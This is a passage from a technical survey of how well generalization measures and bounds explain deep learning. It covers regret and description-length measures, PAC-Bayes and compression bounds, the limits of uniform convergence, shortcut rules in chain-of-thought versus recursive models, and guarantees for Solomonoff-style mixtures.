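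*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected to averaging, because a good average can hide settings in which a measure always fails. The team trained thousands of networks on two data sets, varying width, depth, learning rate and the number of training examples. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and judged each measure by its worst result under any single kind of change.

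By this standard, no measure did better than a coin toss. Each one predicted the wrong direction 100% of the time for at least one kind of change. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but none reliably predicted the effect of changing width or depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures were right in a large fraction of those cases.

This test is severe, but a measure that fails it may still be useful for a narrower purpose. Dziugaite and colleagues chose it because they wanted a theory of why networks generalise, and they think such a theory should be judged by its weakest prediction. They warn that a measure can correlate with error without affecting it, and give the example of linear classifiers. One can prove an error bound that depends on the length of the weight vector, but doubling every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. Any correlation between length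 and error may come from how training works.

### Measures that change when the predictions do not

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found the same problem in deep networks. They made small changes to the training of a 50-layer network on pictures of clothing. With few training examples, the path norm was about 100,000 under one common training algorithm and about 0.1 under another, although the test error barely changed. Lowering the second algorithm's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the norm to 100,000 or more.

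A PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the training algorithm, but its values were almost identical for MNIST, the clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, although the networks make far more errors on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. This probability is the sum of the prior probabilities of all the weight settings that fit, so its negative logarithm is a description length for the labels. The bound ranked the three data sets correctly and followed the fall in error as the training set grew.

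However, this probability depends only on the architecture and the data, so it is the same for two networks that differ only in their training. Most of the variation in the larger comparisons came from differences in training. Zhang and Louis also had to approximate the probability with a Gaussian process, a simpler statistical model that very wide networks resemble.

### Regret on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

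Yang, Shi and colleagues reported the strongest correlations for a description-length measure. They used regret, which is the prequential code length minus the code length of the same labels under the final network. They trained 540 networks, each on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 20 repetitions of every combination of three depths, three strengths of weight decay and three batch sizes. The correlations include only networks with training accuracy above 85%.

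| Measure | Correlation with gap in loss | Correlation with gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Information in the weights about the training data | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Information in the weights and internal activations, combined | 0.84 | 0.72 |

These are Pearson correlations, which measure how close the points lie to a straight line. Kendall's τ between regret and the gap in loss was 0.68, so ranking by regret put about 84% of pairs in the correct order.

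The comparison with weight information is limited by how that information was estimated. Yang and colleagues took the figures for the other measures from an earlier study of the same combinations of settings. That study had to approximate the distribution of the weights with a high-dimensional Gaussian, and Yang and colleagues attribute the low correlations to this method. The true amount of information in the weights might predict the gap much better.

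On CIFAR-100 they trained 99 networks on all 50,000 images and found similarly strong correlations. Three of the networks had negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on any description length. Strong weight decay had kept these networks' training accuracy below 25%, so they had learned too little for the theorem about regret to apply. Their generalisation gaps were also small, and points that are low on both measures can strengthen a Pearson correlation.

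Many of the networks have the same or similar settings. The 540 CIFAR-10 networks cover only 27 combinations of settings. Of the 99 CIFAR-100 networks, 57 differ from the standard one only in their rate of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. Jiang and colleagues warn that when only one or two settings vary, a setting may affect both the measure and the gap even if the two are not directly linked.

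### Held-out performance inside the regret

The prequential code encodes each block of labels before the network trains on it, so regret reflects performance on unseen examples. Jiang and colleagues say that a complexity measure should have no access to a validation set (examples held out to check a model). Computing regret requires no separate validation set, but each block serves as one before it becomes training data.

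The overlap with the gap is exact. Since regret and excess description length differ only in subtracting the training loss or the test loss, for n labels

regret / n = (test loss − training loss) + excess description length / n.

The gap in loss is thus being correlated with a sum that includes it. If the excess were unrelated to the gap and its standard deviation across networks were 42% of the gap's, the correlation would still be 0.92.

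This does not make a high correlation inevitable, because the excess could vary much more than the gap, or fall as the gap rises. Among these networks, those that predicted poorly during training also tended to have a large gap at the end. This is weaker evidence for Occam's razor than a correlation with a description length computed without predicting unseen examples would be.

The published comparison sets regret only against estimates of information, none of which uses the loss on unseen images. A fairer comparison would include a simple validation measure, such as the loss on the last block minus the final training loss. With 40 blocks of the sizes Yang and colleagues used, the last block contains about 1,800 of the 15,000 images, and the network that encodes it has trained on the other 13,200. If the validation measure predicted the gap as well as regret does, the earlier blocks would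 add nothing to the prediction.

### Why the error bound for regret is vacuous

The PAC-MDL bound that Yang and colleagues derive from regret is vacuous for deterministic training, because each description has to state the split between training and test sets. The full formula shows that this remains true when the network makes training errors. With n training examples, t test examples and an average regret of R, the bound permits any number of test errors that a random split would reach with a probability no lower than the threshold

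(δ/2) · 2^(−2R/δ) / C(n + t, n).

If the network makes a errors on the training set and gets every test label wrong, the probability that a random split puts t of the a + t errors in the test set is

C(n, a) / C(n + t, a + t) = C(a + t, a) / C(n + t, n).

C(a + t, a) is at least 1, while (δ/2) · 2^(−2R/δ) is below 1 because the theory assumes R is not negative. The probability is therefore always above the threshold, so the bound always permits a test error of 100%.

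Suppose six examples are split into four for training and two for testing. There are 15 possible splits. If the network gets all the training labels right and both test labels wrong, one of the 15 splits puts both errors in the test set. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is at most 1/600, even if the regret is zero.

The version for training with random choices fails in the same way. It limits the relative entropy between the training error and the error on both sets together. Splitting the data into 50,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples is enough to make the limit at least 0.54 nats. A network that makes no training errors but gets every test label wrong has a relative entropy of only 0.18 nats, well within that limit. Only the correlations therefore support regret as a predictor.

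### Limits on what a bound can explain

Two theoretical results suggest that the difficulty goes beyond the choice of measure. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, began with an experiment on MNIST. As the number of training examples, n, increased, the test error of a five-layer network fell roughly in proportion to n^(−0.43), but two well-known bounds based on the size of the weights rose in proportion to n^0.68 or faster. The mismatch was smaller when training used larger batches.

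They then constructed a linear classifier for which a whole family of bounds must fail. Each input has a few informative numbers and a very large number of random ones. The classifier computes a score, which is positive if the prediction is correct:

1. The informative numbers add 4 to the score for every example.
2. On a training example, the random numbers add about 32, because training has stored them in the weights.
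3. On a new example, they add almost nothing, so the score is about 4 and the prediction is correct.
4. If someone reverses the sign of the random numbers in a training example, they subtract about 32. The score is then about −28, and the prediction is wrong.

The classifier thus has almost no population error, but it misclassifies every example in the reversed copy of its training set, which was just as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training and population error for all the classifiers that training could produce, on nearly all possible training sets at once. It must therefore allow for a classifier paired with its own reversed set, where the difference is almost 100 percentage points.

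In that pairing, the training error is higher than the population error, so the argument might not apply to a bound that limits only how far the population error can exceed the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this but show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which researchers usually state in that direction, also become nearly vacuous in their examples. They found the same behaviour in a two-layer neural network trained to separate points on two spheres.

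A bound is uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no bound can be uniformly tight if it depends only on the training set, the chosen hypothesis and the class of hypotheses, and the class can fit far more examples than are available.

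Suppose there are 1,000 images, any labelling of them is possible, and a hypothesis fits the 500 in the training set. The hypothesis may have come from an algorithm that always outputs it, and it may happen to be right on all 1,000 images. It may instead have come from an algorithm that fitted the 500 labels and guessed the rest, in which case it is wrong on about 250 of the 1,000. The training set and the hypothesis are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the error based only on them must be off by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one case.

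Knowing the algorithm helps only partly in finding a tight generalisation bound. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain kinds of problem well, no generalisation bound for that algorithm can be tight on all sources of data. A tight bound therefore needs explicit assumptions about either the data or the algorithm.

The first theorem means that no code gives a tight bound for every problem, but a particular code may still give one for the images or text that people care about. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that uniform tightness may be the wrong requirement, since anyone can check how tight a bound is for a given trained model.

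### Replies from work on compression

One reply to Nagarajan and Kolter is to apply the bound to a simpler substitute for the trained network. In their linear example, setting the weights on the random numbers to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters and low error, for which the bound is useful. They answer that this wouldn't fully explain why the original classifier generalises.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy show in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2019) how such substitutes can still help. They study a classifier that fits its training data and has low population error but does not belong to any fixed class with a tight two-sided bound. They bound its error using related classifiers that do belong to such classes. When the related classifier is a compressed network, the simplest bound is that the original network's error is at most the compressed network's error plus the probability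 that the two disagree on a new input. If the compressed network is wrong at most 16% of the time and the two disagree on 3% of inputs, the original is wrong at most 19% of the time. Estimating the disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, tested whether compression bounds get worse when the data lose their structure. Their bound on CIFAR-10 error was 58% for networks trained from scratch. On the original images, convolutional networks, which look for local patterns, had lower error bounds than fully connected ones. When the researchers shuffled the pixels, the convolutional networks lost this advantage in both bounds and test results. Every bound rose to 100% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

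These predictions are correct for large changes to the data, but they are less useful for judging which of two networks trained on the same data will do better. Zhang and Louis also found that most of the bound came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and rose towards the test error as the training set grew, while the description length stayed almost constant. A constant length is reasonable if the same rule explains all the data, and its effect on the bound still shrinks as the training set grows. But because most of the bound is training error, description length plays only a small part in the explanation.

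Lotfi and colleagues lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 17% by training the base model on part of the data and calculating the bound on the rest. They argue that this explains little about generalisation. The further update had such a short description that the bound amounted to checking the base model on a validation set, much as regret includes performance on unseen blocks.

Lotfi and colleagues' bounds also favour networks with fewer parameters, although larger networks tend to generalise better. They suggest that better compression methods might reverse the bounds' ranking. They do not claim that a network must be compressible to generalise, so a network with a long description could still have low error even if the bounds are correct.

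## When new data differ from the training data

The description-length bound covers new examples only if they come from the same source as the training examples. People often use a trained model on other data, such as longer documents, harder problems or photographs taken somewhere new, where a preference for short descriptions can lead to the wrong rule. Learners that average over many rules have a different guarantee, which holds for any inputs in any order, but it limits only their total loss and requires them to keep learning.

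### Rules that agree on the training data

Yang, Li and colleagues consider a rule that accepts a string if it is a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. Suppose the training inputs are all 31 binary strings of up to four digits, including the empty one. Only 01 and 0011 fit the pattern, so a rule that accepts just those two strings classifies every training string correctly. This rule can also be shorter than one that compares the lengths of two blocks. If it is, an MDL learner would choose it and wrongly reject 000111 and every longer string that fits the pattern.

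A shortcut here is a rule that fits the training data and has a shorter description than the intended rule. It can be a general rule rather than a list of cases. Suppose the task is to decide whether two marked points lie opposite each other on a ring. If the two points in every negative training example lie on separate rings, the simpler rule of checking whether the points are connected gives the right answer on all the training data. It gives the wrong answer for two neighbouring points on one ring, which are connected but not opposite.

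The training data alone cannot determine which rule is right. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) consider functions with 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs. If a learner has seen that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, about 288 quintillion functions fit those observations. One is f(x) = x. Another takes the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19, and it maps 0 to 9 rather than 0.

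The error bound doesn't guarantee low error on the new data either, because a rule can be wrong on every input that never occurs in the training source and still have a population error of zero. The bound carries over only if the change is mild. If no input is more than C times as common in the new source as in the old one, the error grows at most C-fold. For a 100-bit rule that fits 10,000 examples, the limit rises from 0.7% to 7% when C is 10, and reaches 100%, which makes it vacuous, when C is about 140.

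### The cost of reading the whole trace

Yang, Li and colleagues study this problem in language models that solve tasks in steps. A chain-of-thought model writes all its steps into one growing text, the trace, and reads the whole trace before choosing each token. A recursive model opens a fresh context for each subtask and copies only the answer back.

In the expression add(square(double(2)), 1), every result keeps only its last digit. The recursive model computes double(2) in one context and gets 4, squares it in another and gets 6, then adds 1 to get 7. By the final addition, its context no longer contains the 4, while the chain-of-thought model's context still contains every earlier number.

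The chain-of-thought model can also imitate the recursive one. The trace marks where each subtask starts and ends, so the model can identify the open subtask, ignore everything else and apply the same rule. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that, for a simplified kind of Transformer, this adds a fixed number of layers and multiplies the number of parameters by at most a constant. If the recursive rule can be described in L bits, the imitation needs at most CL + C₀ bits, where C and C₀ don't depend on the task or the training data.

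The limit on error for data from the same source therefore rises by roughly a factor of C. With a 10,000-bit rule and a million examples, the limit is 0.7%, and it would rise to 2.1% if C were 3. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that the actual errors are similar. However, an experiment with small Transformers was consistent with the comparison. The recursive model needed fewer training expressions to reach high accuracy, but the chain-of-thought model caught up when the training set was large enough.

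### Why a shorter rule can fail

Access to the whole trace adds little to the MDL learner's description length, but the learner may not choose the imitation. It chooses the shortest rule that fits, and more rules are available when it can use the whole trace.

Let g be the shortest rule that fits the training data when it reads only the current subtask. Let f be a rule that fits the same data when it reads the whole trace. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that if f has a shorter description than g, f answers at least one training subtask correctly inside its trace but incorrectly when given that subtask alone.

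f must get at least one training subtask wrong when given that subtask alone. Otherwise f would fit the training data while reading only the current subtask, and g, which is longer than f, would not be the shortest rule that does so.

A recursive model can't fail in this way. Its answer depends only on the subtask, so if it solves a subtask correctly in training, it will also solve that subtask correctly in any new context. This isn't guaranteed for subtasks that weren't in the training data.

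Hiding the surroundings amounts to using a different code. Every rule that depends on them gets an infinite description length and therefore zero prior weight, while the other rules keep the length of their local version. The Kraft sum is still at most 1. The knowledge of which text matters comes from the designer instead of the data.

Adding isolated subtasks to the training data would remove the failure described in the theorem, because f would have to answer them correctly. But f could still answer the same subtasks incorrectly in unfamiliar contexts.

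### Longer traces and planted shortcuts

Yang, Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model on expressions with traces of up to 595 tokens, then tested them on longer ones:

| Trace length, relative to the training limit | Recursive accuracy | Chain-of-thought accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
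| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing a digit at random gives 10% accuracy. Subtasks longer than any in training partly explain the recursive model's decline on the longest traces. Without the expressions that contained them, the model's accuracy was 85.0%.

Untrained positions, rather than shortcuts, may explain most of the chain-of-thought model's collapse. These Transformers learn a separate set of numbers for each position in the text, and training on short traces leaves the numbers for later positions untrained. Yang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment doesn't identify what the model learned, so they ran another with planted shortcuts.

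In one version, each expression has the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a long calculation with the result z. In the training data, Y always made the final answer equal z. If z is 3, squaring twice gives 81, and only the last digit, 1, is kept, so Y is 2 and the answer is 3. The chain-of-thought model can copy the 3 from earlier in the trace. The recursive model receives only 1 and 2 at the final step, and it can't recover z from the 1 because squaring 7 twice also gives a number ending in 1. In the test, Y was random. If Y is 5, the correct answer is 6, but copying still gives 3.

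They tested six such shortcuts on 300 expressions each:

| Shortcut visible in the trace | Recursive accuracy | Chain-of-thought accuracy | Chain-of-thought answers matching the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the result of Z | 87.3% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| Copy a hidden intermediate number | 86.0% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| Add the first three results inside Z | 95.7% | 10.3% | 88.0% |
| Add the last three results inside Z | 99.7% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
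| Add the positions of the zeros inside Z | 97.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% |
| Check whether the answer's position is odd or even | 99.7% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

On expressions like those in training, the chain-of-thought model scored at least 99.7% in all six versions. Most of its errors in the test matched the planted shortcut, which is good evidence that it had learned the shortcut.

The experiment doesn't show that the networks learned the shortcuts because they were shorter, since nobody measured the trained networks' description lengths. The planted shortcuts also worked on every training example, which may be rare in natural data. Isolation helps only if the current subtask contains all the necessary information and doesn't reveal the shortcut. Yang, Li and colleagues left out variants that broke either condition, after finding that the recursive model could fail on them too.

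### A guarantee for any sequence of inputs

A learner that averages over rules has a guarantee that doesn't depend on where the inputs come from. Let each rule h give probabilities to the labels, and let Pr(D | h) be the probability it gives to the whole sequence of labels D. The mixture weights the rules by the description-length prior:

M(D) = Σ 2^(−L(h)) Pr(D | h).

Suppose h* is the true rule. It contributes one term to the sum, and no term is negative, so

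M(D) ≥ 2^(−L(h*)) Pr(D | h*).

Taking negative logarithms gives

−log₂ M(D) ≤ −log₂ Pr(D | h*) + L(h*).

The left-hand side is the mixture's total loss in bits when it predicts the labels one at a time. To predict each label, the mixture averages the rules' predictions, weighted by how well each rule has predicted the labels so far. Its total loss therefore exceeds that of the true rule by at most L(h*) bits, however many labels there are.

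The derivation does not depend on where the inputs come from. As Ebtekar and colleagues note, the inequality holds even if an adversary chooses the data. It also holds for every other rule in the mixture, so h* does not have to be true, as long as it predicts well on both the old and the new data.

Suppose h* takes 100 bits to describe and is always right. Each wrong prediction adds at least one bit to the loss, so the mixture can make at most 100 wrong predictions in a billion. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) restates a theorem of Solomonoff's that applies when the labels are partly random. The expected sum of the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones is at most L(h*) ln 2, or about 69 in this example.

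### Bushnaq's extension to neural networks

Solomonoff's mixture runs over all programs, so no computer can calculate it. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) first derives a version for programs with fixed limits on length, running time and memory. This version's total loss is at most the loss of any such program plus that program's description length.

Bushnaq then replaces programs with the parameter settings of a neural network. The prior is uniform over a box of settings. The learner averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by their probabilities, and updates those probabilities by Bayes's rule after every label. A function gets more prior probability if more settings produce it, although the prior has no explicit preference for simplicity.

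Choose any setting w* and a tolerance ε. Consider all the settings whose log-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε bits on every possible input, and let V be their share of the box. Then after N labels,

expected total loss ≤ expected total loss of w* + log₂(1/V) + Nε.

The proof is nearly the same as before. The settings in this region together have a prior weight of V, and each gives the N labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives them. For example, if V is 2^(−500) at a tolerance of 0.01 bits, the learner loses at most 600 bits more than w* over 10,000 labels, or 0.06 bits per label.

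The quantity log₂(1/V) resembles the description length behind the local learning coefficient, but it requires settings to agree with w* on every input, not just on average over the training source. A weight that affects only unfamiliar inputs takes no bits under the average measure but can take many under the stricter one. Settings that agree on every input also agree on average, so log₂(1/V) is never the shorter description at the same tolerance. Bushnaq leaves open how much longer it is and how to estimate it for real networks.

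If inputs can be arbitrarily large, the limit may be infinite. In a classifier whose score is a weight times the input, any change to the weight has an effect on the score that grows without bound as inputs get larger, so the region has no volume. Bushnaq suggests leaving out inputs that the learner will never receive, such as images above a certain brightness.

The bound applies to exact Bayesian averaging, not to ordinary training by gradient descent. It is also unclear whether a uniform prior over a network's parameters resembles a prior over programs. Bushnaq conjectures that a mixture over programs could do almost as well as one over network parameters, but thinks the reverse is probably false for many architectures.

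### When the losses come

This guarantee is compatible with the shortcut theorem because it limits the total loss but not the loss at any particular time. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) point out in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that Solomonoff's mixture is too general for useful statements about individual predictions.

In the example with strings of 0s and 1s, if the list takes 20 bits, the intended rule takes 30, and no other rule fits the training data, the mixture gives the list 1,024 times as much weight as the intended rule. When the string 000111 arrives, the mixture gives the correct label a probability of 1 in 1,025, a loss of about 10 bits. That label rules out the list, so the mixture predicts correctly from then on.

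Recovery can take longer when there are many competing shortcuts. If the intended rule took 1,000 bits to encode, the mixture could get all 300 of Yang, Li and colleagues' test expressions wrong without violating the guarantee, even if it had made no errors on a million training examples.

Chernov and colleagues also bound the future loss. Apart from a constant, it is at most the number of bits needed to describe the true rule to someone who already has the past data, plus the bits needed to state the number of past items. Suppose a sequence repeats one random 512-by-512 colour image forever. The original bound is about 6.3 million bits, but after the first image, the new bound is only a constant. The improvement is smaller when the past data reveal little about how the rule treats new inputs.

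The guarantee also requires the learner to see the correct label after each prediction and update its weights. If the mixture in the string example stopped updating after training, it would lose 10 bits on every longer balanced string, and its total loss would grow without limit. The guarantee likewise doesn't limit the total loss of a network with fixed weights and no feedback.

### Following one rule instead of a mixture

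An MDL learner that updates after every label can still do much worse than the mixture. Poland and Hutter give an example, shown here with 1,024 rules that each have a 10-bit description. The true rule labels every item 1. The other 1,023 rules each label items 1 up to a different point and 0 from then on.

At every step, one of the remaining rules predicts a 0. Because all the descriptions are equally long, a learner that follows a single shortest rule may have chosen that one. It then makes an error, eliminates that rule and moves to another, which may fail on the next item, so it can be wrong 1,023 times in a row. The mixture gives the failing rule only its share of the weight, about one in a thousand at first, and loses 10 bits in total.

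For a true rule of L bits, the mixture's total error is at most proportional to L. Poland and Hutter prove a limit for MDL that is proportional to 2^L, and show that it can't be improved in general. In another of their examples, which concerns the bias of a coin, the total error is just as large but less harmful than it was here, because it consists of small errors spread over a very long time.

### Networks that approximate the mixture

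A language model trained on many kinds of text may approximate a mixture over the sources of its training data, weighted by how common each source is. Its predictions would match the mixture's if training reached the lowest possible expected loss. Researchers disagree about whether networks approximate Solomonoff's mixture in particular. Ebtekar and colleagues think there is preliminary evidence that they do, while *Solomonoff induction* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that Solomonoff's theory explains why deep networks favour simple functions.

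A model can approximate the mixture closely on average and still do much worse than it on a rare source. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a model whose expected total loss on a sequence is within η bits of the mixture's. Suppose η is 0.01, and one source has a weight of 2^(−20), or about one in a million. This source always produces the same sequence, which begins with a string that no other source produces. A model could match the mixture everywhere else but guess at random on the next 10,485 binary labels after that string. Each guess adds at most one bit to the loss, and the string has a probability of only 2^(−20) under the mixture, so the expected loss rises by less than 0.01 bits. When that source does appear, the model loses 10,485 bits on those labels, whereas the exact mixture would lose at most 20 bits on the whole sequence.

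In general, the extra error on a source with weight w can be of order η/w, though its average over the sources in their training proportions is only of order η. Li and Teng also show that in intermediate cases, where no source is more than C times as common in use as in training, the extra error is at most of order log C + Cη. They see this as a reason to add training data for rare but important tasks. For instance, raising a source's weight from one in a million to one in a thousand lowers the worst-case term η/w by a factor of a thousand.
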